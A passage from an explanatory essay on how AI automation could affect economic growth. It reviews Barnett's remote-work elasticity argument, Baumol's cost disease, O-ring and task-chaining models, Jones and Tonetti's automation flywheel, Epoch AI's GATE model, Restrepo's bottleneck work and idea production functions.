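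In the optimistic scenario, σ is above one, so no task is essential and output keeps rising as long as the number of AI workers does. Under Barnett's function, a hundredfold increase in remote work makes the economy about 30 times as large, and a thousandfold increase makes it about 300 times as large. He writes more cautiously that a tenfold expansion "seems probable" and that a hundredfold one is not out of the question.

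Barnett's main evidence for such a high elasticity comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. He argues that GDP would have fallen much further if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes. Fitting his production function to US data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number.

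The pandemic is weak evidence about whether more desk work could replace work done in person. The tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, while nurses, builders and warehouse staff mostly kept working in person or stopped working. Government support also kept up incomes and spending, and official statistics may not reflect a fall in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video.

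Barnett acknowledges the problem with quality, but also considers another explanation, that a large share of work could always have been done remotely and people came to the office for a small gain in productivity. He thinks his conclusion would still hold, since AI could then take over more of the economy. But the effect would be much smaller. If 60% of spending went on remote work and σ were 0.3, making that work free would raise output by 48% if nobody moved to other work, or to 3.7 times its old level if all the freed resources did. Both gains are large, but neither is close to 30 or 300 times.

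Even if Barnett has measured today's elasticity correctly, it could change when one kind of work becomes a thousand times more abundant. His figure reflects fairly small changes in the mix of work.

A hypothetical surveying firm offers two products that buyers value equally. A desk survey takes nine hours at a desk and one hour at the house, while a full survey takes one hour at a desk and nine at the house. With 1,000 hours of each kind of work, the firm completes 100 of each survey, or 200 in all. If AI supplies more desk hours, the firm shifts from full surveys to desk surveys, and every ten extra hours yield one extra survey. Ten extra hours at houses would yield the same. An economist studying the firm would conclude that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity of substitution. But once desk hours reach 9,000, the firm is making 1,000 desk surveys and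 no full ones, five times its original output. Each survey still needs an hour at the house, so more desk work can't raise output further.

As remote work gets cheaper, people across the economy buy more of the products that use a lot of it, and at first this makes remote work look like an excellent substitute for in-person work. How far this shift can go depends on how much in-person work the products that rely most on remote work still need. That amount can't be inferred from data on small changes, so a high elasticity of substitution today is weak evidence for a forecast of thirtyfold growth.

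### What economists have measured

No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between the tasks AI can do and the ones it can't, so both sides borrow estimates from elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti use the elasticity between capital and labour. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of it from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They say this average is high because journals and researchers favour some results over others, some studies rely on comparisons between countries, and some leave out one of the conditions that describe how firms choose their capital. Without these problems, the average would be 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval and around 0.4 to 0.5 from Young.

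Estimates of σ from real firms should be treated as an upper limit, because they combine two responses to cheaper machines. Firms use more machine work alongside the same human tasks, and they also give machines some tasks that people used to do. σ describes only the first response. Even with this limit, the possible gains vary widely. If no workers moved to other work, free cognitive work would raise output by 19% with σ at 0.3 and by 158% with σ at 0.7.

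Barnett prefers to look at skilled and unskilled labour, because remote jobs tend to require a degree. He relies on a review of earlier studies for the elasticity of substitution between them. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, gives an average of 4 after corrections and a lower bound of 2. An earlier draft, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021), came to the opposite conclusion. It examined 729 estimates with an average of 1.9 and concluded that the true value for the United States was between 0.6 and 0.9.

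The two versions disagree about which way selective publication distorts the literature. Most studies estimate one divided by the elasticity, so when that estimate is close to zero, an error in it becomes a much larger error in the elasticity. Because a revision can move the estimated elasticity above or below one, it is a poor basis for deciding whether the gain is limited or unlimited. It also fits the question loosely, since some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons and dentists, cannot operate from home.

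Barnett takes his pessimistic elasticity of 0.5 from studies of how consumers trade off food against other goods. He calls it a lower bound, but the corrected estimate for capital and labour is lower. Values between 0.3 and 0.7 seem the most defensible for large changes in the amount of cognitive work, mainly because some direct evidence from computers also points to an elasticity below one.

### Cheap computers and Baumol's cost disease

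A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but the share of income paid to computers in American private business has not kept growing. Jones and Tonetti find that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use vastly more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

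The fall in computing's share of spending, from 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, implies an elasticity (σ) below one. The many new tasks that computers have taken on since 2000 would have raised the share, and so would cheaper computing if σ were above one. The fall is much weaker evidence of how far below one σ is. At σ = 0.3, a task's share of spending changes roughly with its relative price to the power of 0.7. Even a tenfold drop in the price of computing would have cut the share to about 0.9% if computers still did only what they did in 2000. The share is still 3.0% because computers spread to other tasks, because σ is higher than 0.3, or both.

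The figures come from a 2024 data release and miss most of the recent spending on AI. A lasting rise in the computer share would suggest that AI was taking over new tasks faster than its price was falling.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens when this pattern holds across an economy. Suppose that half of all spending goes to an industry whose productivity grows by 10% a year, and half to one that never improves. Output at first grows by 5% a year. But with σ = 0.5, the improving industry's share of spending falls to 27% after 20 years and 12% after 40, because its prices fall faster than the quantity people buy rises. Output growth therefore slows to 2.7% a year and then to 1.2%.

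Meanwhile the other industry becomes more expensive. A haircut takes as long as it ever did, but salons have to pay enough to keep hairdressers from leaving for other work, so the price of a haircut rises relative to that of a computer. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. It results from progress, and people can afford more haircuts as well as more computers than before, but it slows the growth of the whole economy towards that of its slowest-growing essential parts.

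An industry can also grow when it mechanises. Barnett contrasts American farming, which shrank to between 1% and 2% of GDP as it mechanised, with textiles in industrial Britain, which grew. Exports were a large part of that growth. A single country that automates cognitive work early might likewise sell it to other countries and grow much faster than the formula allows. The world as a whole could not grow this way, because it has no one else to sell to.

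### Weak links inside a job

Most jobs involve both cognitive and physical tasks. In Barnett's classification, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations. AI's effect on the other 87% depends on how tasks combine within a job, which economists often describe with an *O-ring model*.

Michael Kremer published the first O-ring model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. As Conversable Economist recounts, record cold on launch day had made the seals brittle, and the quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for that. Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so good work on one task makes good work on the others more valuable. If a product needs ten tasks and each reaches 90% of perfect quality, the product is worth only 35% of its full value, and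 perfecting one task raises that to 39%. If the other nine tasks are at 99% instead, perfecting the same task raises the value from 82% to 91%, more than twice the gain.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks machines leave. Even a mediocre machine can then be worth using, because it lets the worker spend more time on the other tasks. For example, a worker has eight hours for four tasks and spends two on each. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, the product is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. When a machine takes one task, the worker has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three, and their qualities multiply to about 19. The firm gains if the machine's quality is above 0.84, which is less than half the worker's earlier quality of 2.

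Time saved on one task also changes what a firm gains by automating another. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may therefore adopt machines for several tasks at once, after a period in which AI improved steadily but changed nothing. They also show that workers can earn more when only some of their tasks are automated, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Exposure ratings, which add up the tasks AI could do, will then overstate job losses.

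Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they are better paid. Jones argues that they do much more than read scans, and that automating three quarters of a job can raise its wage. The wage falls when AI can do every task in a job, as self-driving cars may for Uber drivers. Growing demand for scans may also have helped radiologists, so their case is consistent with the theory but does not prove it.

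### Redesigning work around the weak link

The analysis so far treats the list of tasks and the way they fit together as fixed. Firms can change both, as factories eventually did after electrification. If they reorganise so that people are needed at fewer points, the limit on the gain rises.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of essential steps. A person has to check what AI produces, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the output of the last one. In one example, a data scientist chooses a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a single chain, and the data scientist then checks only the draft.

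The need to check AI's work can lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a task has three consecutive steps, and checking any result takes ten minutes. AI succeeds 90% of the time at the first and third steps and 60% of the time at the second, and each failure requires another attempt and another check. If the second step stood alone, checking AI's work on it would take about 17 minutes on average, so a person who needs 12 minutes should do it. But if a person does the second step within the chain, someone has to check the first and third steps separately, and the total averages 34 minutes. If AI does all three steps, someone checks only the final result. The whole chain succeeds only 49% of the time, but the average total is still just 21 minutes.

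To see whether firms behave this way, Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. They used a language model to help put tasks in order, and for a separate set of business processes they used an order documented by practitioners. In both sets, the steps that AI does are adjacent more often than chance would predict. Among similar steps, AI is more likely to do those whose neighbours it also does. When exposed steps are scattered through a process, people use AI for a smaller share of them. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may resemble each other, but they suggest that the arrangement of exposed tasks matters as well as their number.

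Chains also make the gains uneven. Better AI adds little until it is reliable enough to handle a longer chain, and then the firm hands over several steps at once. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result by considering how people learn. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks that AI could take over in order to stay good at those it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds much more. If this is common, small gains from today's partial automation are a poor guide to later gains.

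But redesign also has a limit. In Demirer and colleagues' model, every step still has to happen, and people have to do the steps AI cannot. As a firm hands more desk work to AI, it gets closer to the point where cognitive work is free, but even then its output depends on people to make visits, do repairs and provide care.

The gain can pass that point only if the work left to people becomes more productive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that this work will improve as slowly as Jones and Tonetti assume. In their model, new ideas raise productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors would have good reason to concentrate on the bottlenecks. Their model also lets capital replace labour on a task but not make people better at it. It therefore leaves out cases such as an electrician who still does the rewiring but finishes the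 repair sooner because AI found the fault.

Even modest help of this kind would matter, because once cognitive work is free, output rises one for one with the output of everything else. At σ = 0.3, tools that made the remaining work 20% more productive would add 20% to GDP, slightly more than free cognitive work would add if no workers changed jobs. Coey acknowledges that he offers no model of his own, but the arithmetic supports his argument. The most valuable AI for growth might be a system that makes electricians and nurses somewhat faster, rather than one that writes better software.

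Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the more radical objection that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog's author expects AI with general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Energy would then be a more likely limit than labour. This is a forecast of when general AI will arrive. Until then, the limit would still apply to AI that leaves physical work to people, though only for a short time if the forecast is right.

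## Whether growth itself speeds up as automation spreads

Making a fixed set of tasks free raises output once. If machines take over a few more tasks every year, output rises every year, but growth speeds up only if the yearly percentage rise gets larger. Machines have been taking over work in the United States for 150 years while growth has stayed near 2% a year, so automation alone is evidently not enough to make growth accelerate.

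### Steady automation with steady growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), explained how the two can go together. In the simplest form of their model, every task is essential, and neither people nor machines ever get better at any task. All progress comes from machines taking over more tasks. Suppose that each year they take over a fraction x of the tasks people still do. The workforce then concentrates on a shorter list and completes more of each task on it, while firms add machines in step. Output per person rises, and in the long run it grows at a constant rate:

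growth in output per person = x / (1 − σ)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, machines need to take over 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year to produce 2% growth. At that rate, people's share of all tasks halves about every 50 years, and growth stays at 2%.

Workers' and capital owners' shares of national income can also stay steady. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines multiply, the tasks they already do become cheaper and take a shrinking share of spending, as computing has since 2000. These two effects can cancel out. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, whose work Jones and Tonetti build on, found that the shares can stay steady even when automation is far from complete, provided machines keep improving.

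If AI doubled x, the formula implies that growth would double from 2% to 4% for as long as the faster pace lasted. Growth would stay at 2% if AI only kept x at its old value, however impressive the newly automated tasks were.

### What automation contributed to American growth

Jones and Tonetti apply a richer version of this model to American data, letting people and machines improve at each task at different speeds. In their draft of 29 March 2026, they still warn that "the numbers may change", and some have changed a good deal between drafts.

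One of its results is that the act of automating adds nothing to productivity. Suppose a surveying firm starts to inspect roofs by drone as soon as a drone costs no more than a surveyor with a ladder. On the day it switches, it saves nothing, because the two cost the same. The gain comes in later years, as drones get better and cheaper while surveyors climb ladders about as fast as they ever did. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth as follows:

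TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline growth rate is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus the gains from everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. Machines raise growth above this baseline only if they improve faster than people, and then in proportion to capital's share of income.

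In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from a measure of labour's productivity that grew by 2.3% a year and subtract the effect of concentrating workers on fewer tasks. They calculate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, the effect is 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points a year, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. All of the growth in TFP must then have come from the machines' advantage, which works out at 3.6 percentage points a year. In the five industries they examine separately, it is at least 3.2 points.

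The small improvement in people over 70 years excludes gains from rising education, because official statistics already count those as an increase in labour rather than in TFP. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They then imagine that machines had improved exactly as they did, but only on the tasks they were already doing in 1950. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, when in fact it rose to 42%. Further progress in machines would have added almost nothing to growth, and 87% of the later growth in TFP would have disappeared. The loss is 28% in farming, 57% in car making and 50% in retail and software, although there the set of automated tasks is held fixed only from 1987, so the loss has had less time to build up.

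The 87% is best read as an accounting result. If engineers had been unable to automate anything new after 1950, they would presumably have worked on something else, perhaps tools that made people more productive. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their calculation leaves this out. The figure is also recent, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

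### Counting automated tasks with ChatGPT

The speed of automation is the only input to this calculation that doesn't come from official statistics. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, after considering hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry. For car making, they had the tool list 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked it what share of each task machines were doing every ten years from 1957 to 2017, and averaged the answers. They call this measurement "heroic". The published instructions for cars include a reference to the fraction of farms that have automated a task, evidently left over from another industry.

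Machines did an estimated 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If they had taken over human tasks at half the measured rate, they would have done about 64% in 2023. The baseline would then rise from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, and the machines' advantage would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In software it would turn negative. The claim that machines improve much faster than people therefore depends on whether the true share in 2023 is nearer 81% or 64%, and a list of tasks that a language model drew up and scored seems too weak a basis for confidence about that.

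Varying σ provides a partial check. At 0.1, the loss from freezing automation falls to 57% of TFP growth. At 0.5, it rises to 134%, so productivity would have shrunk without new automation, and the baseline becomes −0.9% a year. That would require people to have become steadily worse at their tasks, or the economy steadily worse organised, for seven decades. This is hard to believe, so either σ is below 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

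Even so, few people would dispute the general picture that computers have improved faster than the people who use them. But the forecasts also depend heavily on the size of that gap.

### A flywheel with weak links

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore spending on research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Weak links slow it, because the tasks still left to people limit how much each turn raises output.

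The simulation covers two cases. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, which widens the gap to 9.5 points. Jones showed newer runs of both cases in a talk on 1 May 2026.

| | Paper, March 2026 | Talk, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
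| **History continues** | | |
| Growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady growth | +13% | +15% |
| **All machines improve like computers** | | |
| Growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

If past trends continue, growth accelerates, but so slowly that few people would notice within a lifetime. After 40 years, the extra growth leaves incomes 13% higher than they would otherwise have been. An increase in the growth rate from 2% to 3% would produce about the same gain in 13 years.

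If all machines improve like computers, growth accelerates dramatically, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must leave out whatever would stop the process. One possible limit is the supply of land and natural resources, which Conversable Economist notes AI cannot increase.

The dates in this second case should not be taken literally, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already above 4%, a jump that never happened. It is safer to count from whenever machines across the economy start to improve as fast as microchips. Growth would then pass 6% after ten years and approach 10% after twenty, and the explosion would come after about forty. The simulation assumes this rapid improvement from the outset, but it is not obvious why drills, tractors and hospital beds should ever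 improve like microchips. AI might bring that about by designing better machines of every kind.

### When the feedback becomes an explosion

Whether the flywheel settles down or runs away depends on how strongly each turn drives the next. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a single number, Φ (phi). If research spending rises by 1%, Φ is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, before any of the extra output goes back into research. They calculate it as

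Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ_people + s/(1 − s) × θ_machines)

The term λ/(1 − φ) is the percentage rise in the stock of ideas from 1% more research. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier work on how ideas get harder to find, so the term equals one third. The two θ terms are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. The figure for machines is 4.13 if history continues and 9.96 if they all improve like computers. For people, it is 0.5 in both cases. Capital's long-run share of income, s, is about 36%, and the factor s/(1 − s) allows for the extra machines that a richer economy buys. Φ is therefore 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second.

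Suppose population growth makes the economy 1% larger, and it spends 1% more on research. With Φ at 0.95, output per person eventually rises by 0.95%. That pays for more research, which adds another 0.90%, then 0.86%, and so on, for a total of 19%. A population that grows by 1% a year can therefore support 19% annual growth in output per person in the very long run, though the economy takes centuries to get near that rate. With Φ at 2.06, each round is about twice as large as the one before, so there is no steady growth rate.

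This formula applies to an economy in which the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate two other scenarios.

| Tasks that people do in the long run | If history continues | If all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks, permanently | Growth rises slowly, then falls to about 0.5% | Growth rises fast, then falls to about 0.5% |
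| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth climbs slowly towards 19% | Explosion by about 2060 |
| None after some date | Explosion, but not this century | Explosion by about 2060 |

The top row describes AI that never reaches human level. Growth speeds up while machines take over the other 97% of tasks, but afterwards the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the last 3%. Jones and Tonetti guess that this rate is 0.5%, well below today's growth. Growth could therefore speed up for decades and still end up slower than it was before AI, though income would be far higher. If historical trends continue, statistics could not distinguish the three endings for the next 75 years.

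Whether Φ is slightly above or slightly below one matters little for this century, because only a value well above one would bring an explosion that soon. With capital's long-run share at 36%, Φ is just below one. At 38%, Φ would be 1.01, and growth would in theory explode. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the number of years this would take, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate). With Φ at 1.01 and growth starting at 2%, it gives 5,000 years, though population growth, which the formula ignores, would shorten that. With Φ at 2.06 and growth starting at 4.2%, it gives 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

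Jones and Tonetti also derive Φ from their historical data. It is approximately people's rate of improvement plus x/(1 − σ), all divided by the growth rate of total output. If history continues, that is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about one. If we halve ChatGPT's automation rate and change nothing else, Φ drops to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3% a year, so the flywheel does not raise growth. A full recalibration would probably credit people with more of the past progress and raise Φ again, but even the slow acceleration in these simulations is less certain than it looks.

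### Objections to the slow path

Coey, responding to an earlier draft, doubts that AI will leave the model's parameters unchanged. Jones and Tonetti estimate them from decades in which only people did research. If AI helps scientists find and recombine earlier work, φ should rise, and if it helps them choose better experiments, λ should rise too. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would lift Φ from 0.95 to 1.43, even if ideas kept improving machines at the same rate. By the rough formula, the explosion would then be a little under 120 years away. Coey is right that such a shift would change where the economy ends up. But to change the next few decades, AI would have to make research much faster immediately, as well as ease the long-run decline in its returns.

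He also objects that the model has only one stock of ideas. A discovery that improves AI counts the same as one that improves tractors, so the model cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. He suggests adding "digital workers", a kind of labour that investment can expand. The model already contains something similar, because its machines substitute perfectly for people in any task they take over, and firms can buy more of them. But digital workers might change how quickly machines enter new tasks, because a general AI model can learn many office tasks at once, whereas a drill maker has to design a new drill for each use.

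Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, objects mainly to that speed. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks Jones's own model would produce such growth if machines took over tasks as early as he expects. McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another, and that the effects were still too small to appear in the model's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. As evidence, he cites measurements by the research group METR showing that AI can complete steadily longer tasks.

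This is a fair criticism of any forecast based on the average of 1950 to 2023, because a seven-decade average could not have picked up a break in the last three years. But McCluskey relies on measurements of work at a computer and simply asserts that the trend carries over to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. General-purpose learning may shorten the next such delay, but it has not yet done so for nursing or wiring, the tasks that hold back growth in the model.

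### A model with faster automation

*GATE* (2025) describes a model by Epoch AI in which growth rises sharply while people still do most tasks. Anyone can change the model's assumptions online. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on *effective compute*, which is the computing devoted to AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Above a certain threshold, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do them all. Digital workers, which run on the computing power left over after training, do the tasks that AI has learned. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more chips and better software.

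In his review of the GATE model for Epoch, the economist Ben Golub emphasises that the number of human workers grows only with the population, but investors can add digital workers as they add machines. This accumulation is the only way AI raises output in GATE, since technology outside AI never improves in the model.

GATE produces high growth even though it includes weak links. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, as in Jones and Tonetti. By default, displaced workers move immediately to tasks that AI cannot do, which weakens the bottleneck. Users can instead assume that no displaced worker ever finds another task.

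Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* models growth under less favourable assumptions, in which investors are uncertain how far automation will go and overlook some of the wider benefits of research, and workers find it harder to move. In the model, world output still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth exploded around the point of full automation. The paper compares the 12% to the fastest years of East Asian growth, but those countries were adopting technology and methods that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

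The growth formula from the start of this section helps explain the difference from Jones and Tonetti. If computing is abundant on the tasks AI has taken over, other capital keeps pace and σ is 0.5, growth of 12% requires AI to take over about 6% of the remaining human tasks each year when workers move freely, and 12% when none move. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7%. GATE and the slow simulation therefore differ mainly in how quickly machines take over new tasks, and much less in how easily tasks substitute for one another. The middle and extreme scenarios for 2030 from Korinek, Jones and colleagues also get their high growth from a few years of very rapid automation.

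No historical evidence supports a rate of 6% or 12% for the whole economy, although the computer and software industries have managed 3% to 4% for decades. In GATE the rate depends on how much computing full automation would take, which nobody knows, and on how fast investment rises. The default settings plainly make investment rise too fast. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that investment in the model immediately reaches 20% of world output, and calls some of the model's predictions unrealistic. This happens partly because a single imaginary planner makes every decision for the benefit of all households. Unlike real investors, the default planner also knows in advance that AI will eventually do everything, so it has good reason to build data centres long before they pay for themselves.

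Epoch also notes that digital workers in GATE can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. Building the robots would take time and money, so growth would be slower than in the model. However, GATE also leaves out improvements in technology outside AI, which would add to growth.

The growth rate of 12% at 40% automation also assumes that automation is still rising toward 100%. If it stayed at 40%, the gains from automating new tasks would stop. Firms could still add digital workers to the tasks AI had already learned, but with less and less effect. Since nothing else in GATE improves, growth would eventually fall to little more than population growth. So the model supports the possibility of very fast growth before general AI arrives, but only if general AI follows soon after.

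### After the last bottleneck

Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), rank tasks by complexity and let machines handle ever more complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit, and enough economic activity depends on very complex tasks, there is always work that only people can do. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it. The economy can then produce everything with capital alone, and human labour no longer constrains growth. Two economies could therefore look alike for years and then diverge if task complexity has a limit in only one of them.

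Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, shows that human labor can stop limiting growth before machines have taken over every task. He separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from *accessory* work, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. Energy, food, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks. He suggests accessory work might include crafts, live performance and fine dining. As computing becomes abundant, AI takes over all the bottlenecks, but people may keep some accessory work because automating it would waste computing.

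This bears on the top row of Jones and Tonetti's table, in which 3% of tasks hold growth down for ever. With σ below one for all tasks, every task is a bottleneck by construction. Jones and Tonetti count professional sport among the tasks that people might keep for decades. A shortage of electricians would make it hard for an economy to expand, but it is much less clear that a fixed number of football matches would hold back the production of houses, medicines and electricity. If the last tasks left to people are mostly like football, the permanent slowdown in the table would not happen. Jones and Tonetti could reply that people might spend ever more of their income on things that only other people can provide, in which case sport would become a bottleneck after all. That depends on what people want once they are very rich, and today's data offer little evidence about it.

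Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model becomes

output = A × (computing power + human labour, measured in computing power)

where A is the output from one unit of computing power. People and computers no longer depend on each other. A worker is worth the computing power it would take to replace them, and as computing grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Output then grows as fast as computing does.

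Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or by about 29% a year. American income per person still grew at its usual pace of roughly 2% a year over that period, because computers did only some of the tasks. If they had been able to do every bottleneck task, the same increase in computing power would eventually have raised growth to about 29% a year.

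If AI also does the scientific work, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30%. Even then, Restrepo finds no explosion in growth, because he takes the growth of computing as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a richer economy buys more machines and better ideas make each machine more productive, so the growth rate can keep rising.

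Neither treatment of computing is quite satisfactory. Computing was able to grow by 29% a year for decades partly because it was a small industry that drew on the rest of the economy for power, materials and engineers. Once it made up most of the economy, the power stations, mines and chip factories that supply it would have to grow just as fast. If general AI included physical work, robots could build them, but growth would then be limited by how quickly robots could build more robots, mines and power stations.

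## AI in research before it can replace researchers

Making research cheaper with AI could add more to the economy than research's share of spending suggests. Research and development takes about 3.5% of American GDP, so if AI halved its cost, multiplying the saving by that share would give a gain of less than 2%. But this calculation values research at what it costs, and a discovery can be worth far more because every firm can use it at the same time. Faster research could also bring new savings year after year, whereas once AI writes a surveyor's report for nothing, there is nothing more to save on that task.

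Trammell and Korinek give more weight to automating production than to automating research. In the models they review, automating research makes growth accelerate sooner but may not cause the acceleration by itself. AI short of human level cannot run production without people, so until general AI arrives, research is the main way AI could raise the long-run growth rate rather than only the level of output.

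### The idea production function

Growth economists describe research with an *idea production function*. Korinek and colleagues use this version in their scenarios for 2030:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes an hour of work. R is research input, which includes salaries, equipment and computing, and ν is a constant. If λ is one, doubling research input doubles the rate of new ideas, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The term 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, a fixed amount of research could sustain growth indefinitely, and doubling that amount would permanently double the growth rate if λ is one.

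In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that a fixed amount of research does not sustain growth. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has fallen somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

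Research productivity also fell within single technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For crop yields, and for deaths from cancer and heart disease, research productivity fell by roughly 5% a year. New technologies did not make up for these declines, since research productivity fell for the economy as a whole.

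Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers indirectly, by dividing spending on intellectual property, including films and books, by the pay of male graduates. Most of their 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects the 23-fold rise in research effort, because productivity is growth divided by effort and growth did not respond to the increase. One explanation is that ideas have become harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* emphasises another, that new ideas face barriers to implementation. If those barriers explain much of the fall, AI that produces more ideas will mostly add to the number waiting to be implemented.

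### If AI doubled research for good

Suppose that, from today, AI makes research input in every year twice what it would have been. Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and, relying on Bloom and colleagues, 1 − φ at 2.86. Without AI, ideas in their model grow by 1.67% a year. The equation then gives the following path.

| Years after the doubling | Yearly growth in ideas | Stock of ideas, compared with no AI |
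|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | the same |
| 5 | 2.8% | +7% |
| 10 | 2.4% | +12% |
| 20 | 2.1% | +18% |
| 50 | 1.7% | +25% |
| In the end | 1.7% | +27% |

Growth in ideas doubles at first, then falls back because the extra discoveries soon make new ones harder to find. The final gain in ideas is 27%, since 2 to the power of 1/2.86 is about 1.27. The exponent, about 0.35, is the long-run elasticity of ideas with respect to research, and Jones and Tonetti use nearly the same value.

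A permanent doubling of research thus also has a level effect, although it takes decades to arrive in full. A tenfold increase would eventually make the stock of ideas only about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise have been. To most people alive at the time, however, this would seem like faster growth rather than a one-time gain, since the stock would be 68% larger than otherwise after ten years, equivalent to about five extra percentage points of growth a year.

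A lasting increase in economic growth requires a lasting increase in the growth rate of research input. Each additional percentage point of growth in ideas takes 2.86 additional percentage points of growth in research input. In the model, research input has to grow by 4.8% a year to keep ideas growing at 1.67%, while GDP without AI grows by 2%. The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely. The number of AI researchers could grow as fast as the supply of computers they run on, but this helps only with the parts of research that AI can do.

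### Why the 2030 scenarios find so little

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is almost a third higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher. The stock of ideas is 0.2% higher in the substantial scenario and less than 0.1% higher in the modest one.

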